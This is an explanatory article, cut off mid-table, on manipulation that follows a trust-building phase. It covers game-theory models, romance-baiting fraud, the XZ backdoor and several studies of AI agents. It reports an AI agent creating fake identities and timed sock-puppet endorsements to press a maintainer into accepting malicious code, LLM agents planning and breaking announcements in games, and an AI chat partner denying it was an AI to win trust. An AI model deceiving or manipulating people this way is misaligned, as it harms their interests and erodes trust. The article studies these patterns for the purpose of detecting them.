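# Trust-Building Before Manipulation in Dialogue

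## What trust-building before manipulation is

Trust-building before manipulation is a pattern of deception in conversation. The manipulator is accurate, useful or friendly for a while, then makes an unsupported claim or a harmful request, which the target accepts partly because of the earlier behavior. Either party may be a person or an AI system. In romance baiting, fraudsters build a friendship or romance over weeks before proposing a fake investment, but the pattern can also occur within a few minutes of chat.

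An invented eight-turn conversation about household budgeting contains every part of the pattern. Each turn is one message from an adviser and the listener's reply. In turn 1, the adviser suggests reading three months of bank statements before setting any limits. In turn 2, the adviser says that a yearly car insurance premium of £600 comes to £50 a month, so the listener should set that much aside each month. In turn 3, the adviser recommends comparing groceries by price per kilogram instead of price per packet. In turn 4, the adviser explains that paying off the loan with the highest interest rate first saves the most interest. In turn 5, the adviser points out that a forgotten subscription at £12 a month costs £144 a year, and in turn 6 that £1,000 in an account paying 3 per cent earns £30 in a year. The listener can check all of this with a bank statement, a shelf label or a calculator,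 and all of it is correct.

In turn 7 the adviser claims that a savings product called the Harbour Plan cannot lose money, without naming an issuer, a guarantee or any terms. In turn 8 the adviser asks the listener to move £2,000 into the plan that evening. After six good tips in a row, the listener does so.

Turns 1 to 6 are the trust phase. Turn 7 is the switch, the message in which the manipulator first makes the unsupported claim or harmful request. In turn 8, the manipulator asks for money. The six tips give no evidence about whether the Harbour Plan can lose money.

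### Three conditions

A conversation fits the pattern when the early content is good, the later claim or request lacks support of its own, and the target accepts it partly because of the early content. If any of these conditions is missing, the case is a more familiar one. An adviser whose tips were wrong from the start is giving bad advice. An adviser who backs the Harbour Plan with a deposit guarantee that the listener can look up has given a reason to believe the claim. And if the listener would have moved the money on a stranger's advice, the six tips didn't affect the decision.

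A careful reader of the transcript can usually judge whether the tips were good and whether the claim about the plan had support. It is harder to tell whether the tips caused the listener to agree, because the transcript shows only that the listener agreed after six of them. To establish cause, an experimenter has to put the same claim to similar targets with and without the trust phase. Someone monitoring a live conversation can't make that comparison, and can at most identify conversations in which a trust phase may be influencing the listener.

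The conditions don't require an intention to mislead, although the word "manipulator" implies one. An adviser who sincerely believed a glossy brochure could produce the same eight turns, and the listener's £2,000 would be just as much at risk.

### Neighbouring patterns

Trust-building before manipulation looks like ordinary rapport until the manipulation begins. People often make small talk, pay compliments and give good advice without manipulating anyone afterwards. The social psychologist Edward E. Jones coined the term "ingratiation" for making oneself likeable in order to gain influence. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026), a defence for AI assistants against attacks spread over several messages, includes rapport-building among eleven manipulation cues and describes it as an investment in familiarity that prepares later compliance. That description depends on what happens later.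 At turn 6 the budgeting adviser is indistinguishable from an honest one, and a detector that flagged warmth or good advice would mostly flag honest people.

The foot-in-the-door technique uses a small request to prepare a larger one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser named it and first tested it rigorously in 1966, in *Compliance Without Pressure*. They telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked a few questions about the soaps they used at home. Three days later they asked the women to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to list their household products. Of these women, 52.8 per cent agreed, compared with 22.2 per cent of women who received only the large request. In another experiment, they asked residents to put a large sign about careful driving on their front lawns. Of the residents who had earlier accepted a tiny sign on the same subject, 76 per cent agreed,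 compared with 16.7 per cent of those who had received no earlier request.

In the lawn-sign experiment, a different person made the second request, so the effect can hardly depend on trust in the requester. It seems to come from what the target has already done. The budgeting listener, by contrast, had not agreed to any request from the adviser before turn 8, so any influence that carries over comes from the adviser's record.

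Later reviews found a much smaller effect than those percentages suggest. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, pooled the existing experiments and found a correlation of .17 at best, or about a third of a standard deviation. The technique worked only for prosocial topics. An incentive attached to the small request made a difference, but the delay between requests did not. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, found an effect of 0.44 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.29 to 0.59) for prosocial requests such as donating or volunteering. (They report it as a negative number because in their coding positive values mean worse behaviour after a good deed.) They excluded studies with morally neutral requests, such as taking part in market research. Outside foot-in-the-door studies,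 they found no reliable tendency for one good act to lead to another. These averages are therefore a poor guide to how far small favours would prepare someone for a harmful request.

Psychologists also disagree about the mechanism. One popular account, self-perception, is that people who have helped once come to see themselves as helpful. If that were right, a more effortful first favour should produce a larger effect, but *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* reports no such relationship and calls the theory seriously flawed. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, kept self-perception as one of six processes, alongside reactance (the urge to resist pressure), conformity, consistency, attributions and commitment, and argued that their combined effect determines whether the technique succeeds.

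Gradual escalation and task-splitting are mainly known from attacks on AI assistants, and Miah and colleagues list both as cues separate from rapport-building. In gradual escalation, each message moves slightly closer to harmful content than the last, so there may be no single message to mark as the switch. In the budgeting conversation, by contrast, turn 6 is no riskier than turn 1, and the risk rises sharply at turn 7.

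Task-splitting breaks a forbidden request into parts that are harmless one by one. A child who isn't allowed to ask what the birthday present is can ask one parent which shop it came from, the other how big the box is, and a grandparent whether it needs batteries. They would answer such questions from almost anyone, so the child needs no special trust, but their answers together can reveal what the present is. Attackers can combine all these methods, so Miah and colleagues label each conversation with a set of cues instead of a single type.

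### Who manipulates whom

The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 is a well-documented case in which the contributor and the maintainer dealt with each other as people. XZ Utils is a compression library that many Linux systems include, and Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. A contributor under the name Jia Tan did useful work on it for about two years and then planted a backdoor, a hidden way in that would have let an attacker run commands on affected machines without logging in. The programmer Russ Cox dated the steps in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024):

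| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless patch |
| 7 February 2022 | Collin merges a first change by Jia Tan |
| April to June 2022 | Other accounts press Collin to speed up or hand over |
| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan merges changes directly, without Collin |
| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a first release |
| 23–24 February 2024 | Jia Tan adds the backdoor and releases version 5.6.0 |
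| 29 March 2024 | Andres Freund warns the public |

The backdoor came just under 28 months after the harmless patch. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), confirms in *xz backdoor* that versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained the backdoor and that Jia Tan created and signed both. Secondary accounts are less precise about the dates. *Beneath the Mask* (2025), a study of whether contribution records can expose malicious accounts, states that Linux distributions picked up the package a month after the backdoor was added, but Cox reports that Debian added it to its unstable branch on 26 February, two days after the release.

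The case meets all three conditions, though the evidence on cause is mixed. Cox judges the early patches to be fine even in retrospect. The backdoor had no merit, and Jia Tan hid it in test files that nobody was likely to review closely. The useful work was one of several causes of Jia Tan's growing role in the project. Collin wrote in June 2022 that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already" because of all the help. But by then Collin had also told the mailing list about his limited time and long-term mental health issues, and accounts that Cox considers probable fakes were urging him to step aside.

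Even the date of the switch is open to argument. In June 2023 another suspicious account supplied a change that the backdoor later used as its hook, and in July Jia Tan disabled a related feature during automated testing. Either step could have been honest. The public warning came 35 days after the switch if it is dated to February 2024, or about nine months after if it is dated to June 2023.

A person who targets an AI system is usually attempting a jailbreak, a conversation that gets an assistant to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The 4,000 attack conversations that Miah and colleagues collected were generated in the lab, with language models, including GPT-4o, playing the attacker instead of a human.

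Two incidents in which an AI system tried to manipulate a person each show half of the pattern. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test in which an agent built on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, reports from the institute's technical paper that the agent timed a second account's endorsement to appear a few minutes after its own rebuttal, so that it would look like independent feedback. The fake supporters resemble those in the XZ case, but the agent had done no useful work beforehand. The conditions were also unusual, because the institute had switched off the developers' cyber filters and allowed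 open internet access. The institute cannot say how far the agent took the people it was contacting to be real.

In the other incident, an AI agent built trust but is not known to have switched to manipulation. Using the account name Kai Gritun, it submitted technically correct fixes to popular open-source projects without disclosing on GitHub that it was an AI. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* reports that it quickly gained a reputation that would take a human developer months to build. The security company Socket, in an article reposted on longform.social, called the activity non-malicious but warned that such trust could be converted into influence or revenue. Neither incident shows an AI agent building trust and then switching to manipulation.

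Language models can also manipulate in stages without behaving well first. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation by language models, found that obfuscation and sycophancy were more common early in four-turn dialogues, fabrication and fake authority in the middle, and emotional blackmail late. Sycophancy might look like a friendly trust-building phase, but obfuscation would not, because the early content in such a phase has to be good.

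In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment on trust between AI systems. They let two copies of the same model talk for three turns, had one try to persuade the other, and compared the answers with those the model gave in a fresh conversation. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, all since superseded. Rapport made the models significantly easier to persuade, even when the arguments stayed the same. How much a model said it trusted its partner had little correlation, or a strongly negative one, with persuadability and the study's other behavioural measure.

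### Context, filters and two error rates

Three turns of small talk can affect a language model's answer because the model generates each reply from its context, the text it is given at that moment. This usually consists of the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the conversation so far. Buyl and colleagues write the model as a probability π(y | x; z), where y is the reply, x is the input, including the earlier messages, and z is the system prompt. If the budgeting listener were an AI assistant, the six tips would be part of x when it answered turn 8. They would be missing from a new session, meaning a separate conversation, unless someone put them back. Someone therefore couldn't spend two years building trust with a bare model, as happened with Collin, but could do so with an assistant that stores notes and reloads them.

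A safety filter is a program, often itself a language model, that scores text for danger and blocks it or raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A single-message filter scores each message on its own. A conversation-level monitor updates its score at each turn based on the conversation so far, which is called a prefix. To prepare their training data, Miah and colleagues split a conversation of eight user turns into eight prefixes and label each one separately. In the budgeting conversation, the six shortest prefixes contain only sound advice.

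Two rates describe how well such a detector works. Recall is the share of manipulative conversations it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations it flags. If a detector flags 150 of the 200 manipulative conversations in a test set and 30 of the 1,000 harmless ones, its recall is 75 per cent and its false positive rate is 3 per cent. A detector that flagged everything would have perfect recall and be useless, so a buyer can learn almost nothing from a recall figure without a false positive rate.

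The false positive rate in turn depends on which harmless conversations the tester chose. Conversations in which an honest adviser gives six good tips and then recommends a well-documented account are a harder test than a thousand chats about recipes, because they follow the same pattern as manipulative ones. Miah and colleagues used this principle to build 600 training conversations, each of which moves step by step towards a question that sounds sensitive but that an assistant ought to answer.

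## Why a manipulator gains by being accurate first

Giving six sound budgeting tips takes effort and helps the listener, but a manipulator can gain from it because he can't deceive someone who doesn't believe him, as Eilat and Neeman (2023) point out in their study of communication when deception is costly. Economists have worked out when a manipulator gains by earning that belief, how long he should wait before using it, and how much a target should risk on someone with a good record.

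### A sender who may be a friend or an enemy

The economist Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain and can be learned only from conduct. Someone becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information or by doing useful work, and an enemy can do both as well as a friend can. Salonen and Wiberg's *Reputation Pays* (1987), a paper on credibility in politics, draws on Sobel to explain that an enemy therefore has an incentive to act like a friend to gain better opportunities later, and that the partnership lasts until one side exploits the other's trust.

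A simplified game with two periods shows the reasoning. In each period a price is equally likely to rise or fall. The sender knows which will happen and tells the target it will do one or the other. The target gains the stake, s, by acting on a true claim, loses s by acting on a false one, and gets nothing by ignoring the claim. A sender who is a friend receives the same payoff as the target, so a friend always tells the truth. A sender who is an enemy receives the negative of the target's payoff. After each period the target finds out whether the claim was true, and never again believes a sender who lied.

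Period 2 is the last period, so an enemy has no later use for the target's trust and lies. If the target thinks that the sender is a friend with probability p, the target gains (2p − 1)·s₂ on average by acting on the claim, which is positive when p is above one half. A target who starts with p = 0.8 therefore acts, even knowing that any enemy will lie.

In period 1 the enemy compares two plans. If he lies at once, he earns s₁ and nothing afterwards. If he tells the truth, he loses s₁ now and earns s₂ in the next period. That later gain is worth d·s₂ today, where d, the discount factor, is the present value of one unit received a period later. Telling the truth first pays if

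d·s₂ − s₁ > s₁, or d·s₂ > 2·s₁.

With s₁ = 1 and d = 0.9, waiting earns the enemy more than lying at once only if s₂ exceeds about 2.2. Lying at once earns 1, while waiting earns 0.8 if s₂ is 2 and 1.7 if s₂ is 3. When s₂ is above the threshold, the enemy tells the truth in period 1 and lies in period 2, and the target acts on both claims. This is an equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing only its own plan.

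The factor of two appears because an enemy who helps first passes up a gain of s₁ and also hands s₁ to the target. In a conversation, the help itself usually takes much less from him. The budgeting adviser loses nothing when the listener sets aside £50 a month for car insurance. If the help takes nothing from him, the condition becomes d·s₂ > s₁, and a second stake of about 1.1 is enough.

In a chat, the discount factor d mainly reflects the chance that the target stays for another turn, since hardly anyone cares whether a payment arrives now or in ten minutes. If one target in ten leaves after each turn, d is 0.9. Six accurate turns at a stake of 1 would then be worthwhile only if the final stake exceeded about 10.7, or about 1.9 if helping cost the manipulator nothing. A lie about grocery prices might cost the listener £5. If that is a stake of 1, a request for £2,000 is a stake of 400,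 well above either threshold.

### When the target starts out suspicious

If the target thinks the sender is more likely an enemy than a friend, the two-period plan fails because the target won't act on the final claim. In a longer relationship, an enemy may still be able to build trust and then exploit it. Salonen and Wiberg give an example, closely based on an earlier analysis by David Kreps and Robert Wilson, in which a board appoints someone to a post for each of five terms. It can choose a safe candidate, who is worth half a point a term, or an able one, who may be friendly or hostile. The able candidate is worth one point in a term when he follows the board's preferred policy and nothing when he follows the opposite one. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he is friendly, so it would choose the safe candidate if there were only one term.

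In office, a hostile candidate earns 3 points from his own policy and 2 from the board's. Out of office he earns 1 from his own policy. The five terms then go as follows:

| Term | Belief that he is friendly | Board's choice | Hostile candidate's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1/3 | Able candidate | The board's |
| 4 | 1/3 | Able candidate | The board's or his own, with equal probability |
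| 5, if he followed the board's policy in term 4 | 1/2 | Either candidate, with equal probability | His own |
| 5, if he followed his own policy in term 4 | 0 | Safe candidate | His own |

The coin toss in term 4 makes the arrangement stable. If hostile candidates always behaved well in that term, the board would still put the chance that a candidate is friendly at one third in term 5, and would choose the safe candidate. Hostile candidates would then gain nothing from behaving well, so they would stop. If they never behaved well in term 4, good behaviour would prove friendliness, and a hostile candidate would gain by faking it. When they behave well half the time, good behaviour raises the board's estimate to exactly one half.

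A hostile candidate who follows this plan earns 10 points on average, compared with 7 if he follows his own policy from the start. He gains by waiting even though the stakes never rise, because he gives up only one point a term by behaving well, and doing so keeps him in office. The board also does well, averaging about 4.2 points compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate. It can risk trusting someone it thinks is probably hostile because it loses no more in a bad term than it gains in a good one. A manipulator in conversation instead tries to make the last stake larger than all the earlier ones combined.

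### What a good record proves

After three terms of perfect conduct, the board's belief is still one third. The same can happen to a target who receives a run of accurate claims. Suppose the target begins with a probability of 0.8 that the sender is a friend, and friends are right 95 per cent of the time. A friend makes five accurate claims in a row with probability 0.95⁵, or 0.774. If enemies are right only half the time, they manage it with probability 0.5⁵, or 0.031. Bayes' rule weights each figure by the initial belief:

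(0.8 × 0.774) / (0.8 × 0.774 + 0.2 × 0.031) = 0.99.

If enemies imitate friends until the switch, they also produce the record with probability 0.774. The two figures cancel and the belief stays at 0.8. The target has read the same five messages in both cases, and only an assumption about how enemies behave separates near-certainty from no change at all. (A detector that sees only the trust phase faces the same limit.)

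A manipulator can be more accurate than an honest adviser by making only claims that cannot be wrong, such as that £12 a month is £144 a year. Honest advisers sometimes take on harder questions and make mistakes, so if manipulators always stick to safe claims, five accurate claims lower the belief that an adviser is honest to 0.76.

The two assumptions lead to very different decisions about money. Suppose the Harbour Plan, the savings product in the budgeting conversation, would earn the listener £150 if the adviser's claim were true and lose the whole deposit if it were false. Suppose also that an enemy would certainly be lying about it. The probability that the claim is true is then 0.95 times the listener's belief that the adviser is a friend. A listener who expects enemies to give themselves away early has a belief of 0.99, which makes the probability 0.94 and the break-even deposit about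 £2,370. The £2,000 that the adviser asks for therefore looks acceptable. A listener who expects enemies to wait has a belief of 0.8, which makes the probability 0.76 and the break-even deposit £475, less than a quarter of the £2,000. This second listener would have accepted the same £475 before the first tip, so the adviser's record should not have raised the stake, and only evidence about the plan itself could do so.

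A target who controls the stakes can also discourage an enemy from waiting to lie. In the two-period game, with d = 0.9, an enemy lies at once if the second stake is no more than twice the first, so the target finds him out while little is at risk. This threshold applies when helping the target hurts the enemy. If helping does not hurt him, he prefers to wait whenever the second stake is more than about 11 per cent larger than the first.

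### Lies that look like honest mistakes

In Sobel's model, a single lie ends the sender's credibility. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque, 1992) extends the model to senders whose own information is unreliable, such as company insiders and financial gurus. An honest guru sometimes makes a wrong forecast, so a wrong forecast doesn't prove dishonesty. An opportunist can therefore mislead the market repeatedly without the public ever being sure of the dishonesty.

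A discovered lie damages a sender's credibility less when the target already trusts him or when friends often make honest mistakes. Take the numbers from the previous example, where friends make false claims 5 per cent of the time, and suppose the target discovers that an enemy's claim was false. If his belief that the sender is a friend stood at 0.8, it drops to 0.17 and he stops listening. If five accurate claims had first raised it to 0.99, it drops only to 0.83, which is higher than where he began. Where friends are wrong 30 per cent of the time, as they might be about share prices, a belief of 0.8 drops only to 0.55. The target should still stop acting on claims at even stakes, because if enemies always lie, the next claim is true with a probability of only about 0.38.

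This also changes when the manipulator lies. If the target has an even chance of still believing the sender after a lie, the condition for telling the truth first becomes d·s₂ > 4·s₁, and the second stake must exceed about 4.4 instead of 2.2. Waiting to lie is less worthwhile when a lie is less likely to destroy trust. In subjects where honest experts often err, a manipulator may therefore scatter lies among true claims, and the conversation may have no clear switch from truth to lies.

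### Reputations that pay without a final betrayal

An unscrupulous sender may also gain by staying honest indefinitely. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, study a firm that sells to an endless series of customers, each of whom buys at most once. Before each sale the firm announces whether it will deliver high or low quality, and later customers can see whether it kept its word. The firm may be honest, in which case it chooses its announcements freely but always does what it announced, or opportunistic, in which case it can break its promises.

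In their example, a firm earns 1 by delivering high quality when its costs are low and loses 1 by doing so when they are high. If costs are low 60 per cent of the time, a firm known for always delivering high quality averages 0.2 per period. A firm known for keeping its word can promise high quality when costs are low and openly offer low quality otherwise. Customers then stay away when costs are high, and the firm averages 0.6. An adviser, including a manipulative one, can do the equivalent by admitting that some products are poor.

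Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a sufficiently patient firm of either type can secure nearly that much in every equilibrium, as long as customers think it sometimes has no choice about what to deliver, as when a contractor falls ill. If customers don't think this, the firm may earn nothing, because they may suspect anyone who promises high quality, and then even an honest firm stops promising it. The main result concerns promises about the firm's own actions, but an extension covers announcements about the quality of a finished product, which are closer to an adviser's claims.

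A long record of honest service is weak evidence of good character, because an opportunist who expects many more customers also behaves honestly. The danger comes when his incentives change, either because the relationship is about to end or because one unusually large stake comes along.

### Where real conversations differ

In Sobel's setting and the two-period game, the target soon learns whether a claim was true. The budgeting listener can check the insurance sum immediately but may not learn for years whether the Harbour Plan can lose money. Until then, the lie does not reduce the adviser's credibility, and he can ask for another £2,000 the next day.

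The sender in these models also keeps one identity. A person who can open a new account loses only the old one when a target catches him lying. An attacker whose lie fails against a language model without stored notes can start a new session.

In the models, each person is equally reliable on every subject. But an adviser who is right about household budgets 95 per cent of the time may know much less about investments. If friends were right about investments only 60 per cent of the time, the break-even deposit in the Harbour Plan would fall from £475 to about £140, even if the adviser's motives stayed the same.

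A real target also doesn't know the starting probability or how enemies behave. The figure of 0.8 is made up, and no listener has a count of honest and dishonest advisers to replace it with. The stakes in the two-period game are fixed from the start, but a real manipulator usually decides when to raise them and by how much. Slow discovery, easily created identities and control over the stakes all favour the manipulator.

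### Whether AI agents find the strategy themselves

Two studies from 2026 put language models in repeated games where they could gain by deceiving others. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online marketplace where ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), traded for ten rounds. A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, and a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. Buyers discovered the true quality only after paying, so a seller earned $6 by passing off a low-quality product as a high-quality one, compared with $4 for selling a real high-quality product. In the basic market, buyers' ratings were the only deterrent to deception.

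Lei and colleagues report that every seller planned to exploit the end of the game and that 43.4 per cent of answers showed an intention to exploit the opening rounds. They conclude that the agents exploit reputation systems without explicit instruction. However, these figures come from interviews in which the researchers asked each seller two-option questions every round, keeping the answers out of its memory so that they wouldn't affect later play. To test plans for the end of the game, they asked the seller to imagine that this was the final round and that its reputation was about to disappear, and then to choose between switching to low quality for maximum profit and remaining honest. A seller that picks the profitable option may never have thought of it unaided. Low quality also isn't necessarily deceptive, because a seller can label it correctly.

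The figure of 43.4 per cent measures the reverse of trust-building. It is the share of answers that favoured selling low quality while buyers had no history to go on, rather than selling high quality to make a good first impression. The question closest to trust-building was whether the seller would cut prices to gain a high reputation quickly, "potentially to leverage it later", and 23.2 per cent of answers were yes. But the platform fixed all prices, so no seller could have carried out that plan as described.

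What the sellers did is better evidence than what they answered. Low-quality products advertised as high quality made up 26.2 per cent of the units they listed, so deception did occur. Its timing is less clear. In the sellers' written reasoning, themes of deception were rare early on and became much more common in rounds 8 to 10, as a late switch would suggest. Yet low-quality products were most common in round 1, at about 48, and fell to between 10 and 13 a round afterwards. (These counts include correctly labelled products.)

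Sellers also had no real reason to build a reputation, because buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, whatever the ratings. Lei and colleagues note that a seller who understood this and cared only about profit would have cheated from the first round. A direct penalty for lying made more difference. In another version, sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit, which they lost if a buyer proved the claim false. Deceptive sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run.

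As evidence about people, Lei and colleagues cite a finding by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu that negative feedback on eBay sellers rises by 44 per cent before they leave the site. This is consistent with sellers exploiting the trust they have earned, although some may simply be neglecting a business they are about to close.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for planned deception in games. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each, using GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others and then chose its real action. The researchers counted a broken announcement as premeditated if the agent's private plan had already differed from it and the agent then followed the plan.

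By that measure, much of the deception was planned. In one game, five diners split a bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. When all five agents ran on GPT-5.2, they broke 96.7 per cent of their announcements, and had nearly always planned to. Nobody had told them to deceive, but the planning prompt had separate questions about what they would do and what they would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

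An agent building trust would keep its word in the early rounds and break it later. Most of the agents that changed over time instead broke their word less often as the game went on. In the dining game, groups of Claude Opus 4.6 agents broke every announcement in the first round and 6 per cent in the second. GPT-5.2 agents in a game about contributing to a shared fund broke 97 per cent in the first round and 5 per cent in the last. The exception was GPT-5.2 in a game where everyone loses unless someone volunteers to make a sacrifice. The share of broken announcements rose from 10 per cent to 38 per cent by the sixth round, but the agents had anticipated only 4.5 per cent of them in their private plans, so a long-term scheme to win trust is an unlikely explanation.

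These games gave agents little reason to wait before deceiving. The payoffs were the same in every round, and agents weren't told how many rounds there would be, so they couldn't prepare for a final one. Some targets also believed announcements from the outset, which made a trust phase unnecessary. A single Llama agent dining with four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 a round, while each of the others averaged 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round, and Shi and colleagues attribute it to Llama acting on announcements that the Claude agents didn't keep.

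The private plans are limited evidence of intent. Shi and colleagues caution that a plan is text the model generated and may not reflect the computation behind the action. The agents also wrote a new plan each round, and the measure compares that plan only with the same round's announcement and action, so an agent that meant to be honest for five rounds and lie in the sixth would count as honest in the first five. Not every broken announcement harms someone, either. Groups of Llama agents in the dining game usually announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which left all of them better off.

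Neither study shows an AI agent being accurate first in order to deceive later. A direct test would need ratings that affect sales, stakes that grow and an end the agents know about. Researchers would have to draw the evidence from what the agents do over the whole game, without asking them questions that describe the strategy.

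## How people respond to it in experiments

The AI agents in those games rarely waited before deceiving, but romance-baiting fraudsters routinely wait, and their victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Because fraudsters choose their targets and drop anyone who seems unlikely to pay, the losses don't show how much the early friendliness contributed. Measuring the effect of that friendliness requires an experiment in which the researcher decides what each target hears before the request.

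### Romance baiting in three stages

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and 5 victims of the organisations that run these frauds between 2022 and 2025. The organisations operate mainly from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors whom the organisations had forced to take part. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers and money launderers. The researchers use these accounts to describe three stages: contact ("Hook"), trust-building ("Line") and extraction ("Sinker").

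In the contact stage, workers message many strangers, often by using fake dating profiles or pretending to have the wrong number. They ask about jobs, family, hobbies and investing experience. They drop people who seem poor, sceptical or slow to reply, and persuade the rest to move to an encrypted app, where the original platform's safeguards no longer apply.

A fraudster builds trust through weeks or months of daily messages, posing as someone who is usually attractive and well-off and shares the target's interests. The fraudster gradually brings up investing as something this new friend happens to be good at. One victim recalled refusing an offer of help with making money because it seemed risky. The fraudster praised the victim's caution, apologised for any discomfort and suggested that the victim help manage his account instead. He then talked about a shared future, and the victim gave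 in step by step.

In the extraction stage, senior staff take over the conversation and bring the target onto a fake investment platform. The platform shows invented profits and often lets the target withdraw some money early on. When the target has paid in larger sums and tries to withdraw them, the fraudsters make up fees, frozen accounts or technical errors.

Those early withdrawals keep building trust after the switch. By then the fraudster has already falsely claimed that the platform is a real investment, and the withdrawals look like proof. The budgeting listener could set the tips aside and ask for evidence about the Harbour Plan itself, but a victim of romance baiting who asks for evidence about the platform gets fake evidence.

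Contact and trust-building also took up most of the labour in one scam division in Myanmar, where 87 per cent of about 300 staff worked on them. The remaining 13 per cent handled extraction, management, money laundering and technology. Gressel and colleagues worked this out from insiders' accounts, including floor plans sketched by trafficking victims, and from staffing data that personnel staff confirmed. Their abstract applies the figure to scam labour in general, but it comes from this one division. Splitting the work into stages does seem to be common, since 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic handovers between stages.

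Building trust first takes the organisations months of work, much of it on people who never pay, which helps to explain both the early filtering and the size of the final demands. If conversations cost less to run, victims with less money would be worth pursuing. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft replies. None of the accounts described an AI system running the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said this was mainly because trafficked labour was still cheaper.

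### A seven-day trial with human and AI partners

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI system could build trust as well as a person could. They enrolled 32 people from a university community and affiliated networks, and 22 finished the study: 14 women and 8 men, from 12 countries. The researchers told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to text each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. The participants didn't know that one partner was a person and the other an AI system.

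Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on fraudsters' playbooks and victims' chats, but kept the conversation platonic. The human partners were people from the university with six hours of training. The AI partner combined two commercial language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with software that kept track of earlier conversations and made the messages resemble a person's texts. It denied being an AI, as instructed. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

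At the end of the week, participants rated each partner on standard questionnaires about trust and connection. They trusted the AI partner more overall (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in someone (p = 0.004), and weaker for reliability, such as whether the partner would keep a promise (p = 0.076). The AI partner persuaded 46 per cent of participants to install its app, compared with 18 per cent for the human partner.

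Several participants described the AI partner as a good listener, and one called the conversations almost addictive. Some suspected at times that it was an AI, but nearly all of them decided it was human. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Participants may also have noticed signs during the week without minding them much, and answers given after the reveal can't distinguish between the two explanations.

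### Why the trial doesn't measure the effect of trust-building

With 22 participants, the two percentages represent about ten and four people. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but it passes the usual 5 per cent threshold only if all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI partner's. Each participant received both requests, so the comparison depends only on people who agreed to one and refused the other. If all four installed both apps, six people installed only the AI partner's and none installed only the human's. Chance would produce a split that lopsided about 3 per cent of the time. The figure rises to about 7 per cent if three of the four installed both, and about 18 per cent if none did.

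The requests also differed. The human partner recommended a puzzle app and the AI partner a productivity app, and they gave different reasons. The AI partner had prepared its request two days earlier by mentioning a friend's app that it was helping to improve. Some participants may simply have preferred a productivity app to a puzzle one.

Participants also talked more with the AI partner, sending it between 70 and 80 per cent of their messages. The human partners were doing this as part of their ordinary work, while the AI system could give each participant as much attention as they wanted. The result may therefore reflect the amount of attention more than skill at winning trust. Gressel et al. acknowledge that a real fraudster with months of practice might also do better than a colleague with six hours of training.

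Participants may have been trusting the university as well as their partners. The partners introduced themselves as members of the study team, which gave participants reason to think that an app from either of them was safe. Installing an app is also a small request, so the 46 per cent figure can't be used to estimate how many people would hand over their savings. The ten people who dropped out cited lack of time or interest, so those who stayed may have enjoyed chatting more than most people do.

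The trial's main limitation for judging trust-building is that both partners spent a week in friendly conversation with participants before making the request. Some participants might have installed the app if asked on the first day, and the results don't show how many. A larger sample would reduce the role of chance but wouldn't answer that question. To find out, researchers could have the same partner recommend the same app to half the participants on day 1 and to the other half on day 7.

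### When an adviser's early accuracy varies

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied what came before the final claim. In four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size, and rated their confidence. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answer afterwards. The researchers had told the adviser which answer to argue for, whether or not it was correct.

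In the first four rounds, the adviser established a track record by arguing for the correct answer in all four rounds, in two or in none, depending on the group. In round 5, the adviser always argued against the participant's own answer. Some groups learned the correct answer after every round, and others never did. The AI adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The fourth experiment also used other participants as advisers. The table gives the share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer in round 5.

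| Experiment and adviser | Participants learned the correct answers | Four early rounds right | Two right | None right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
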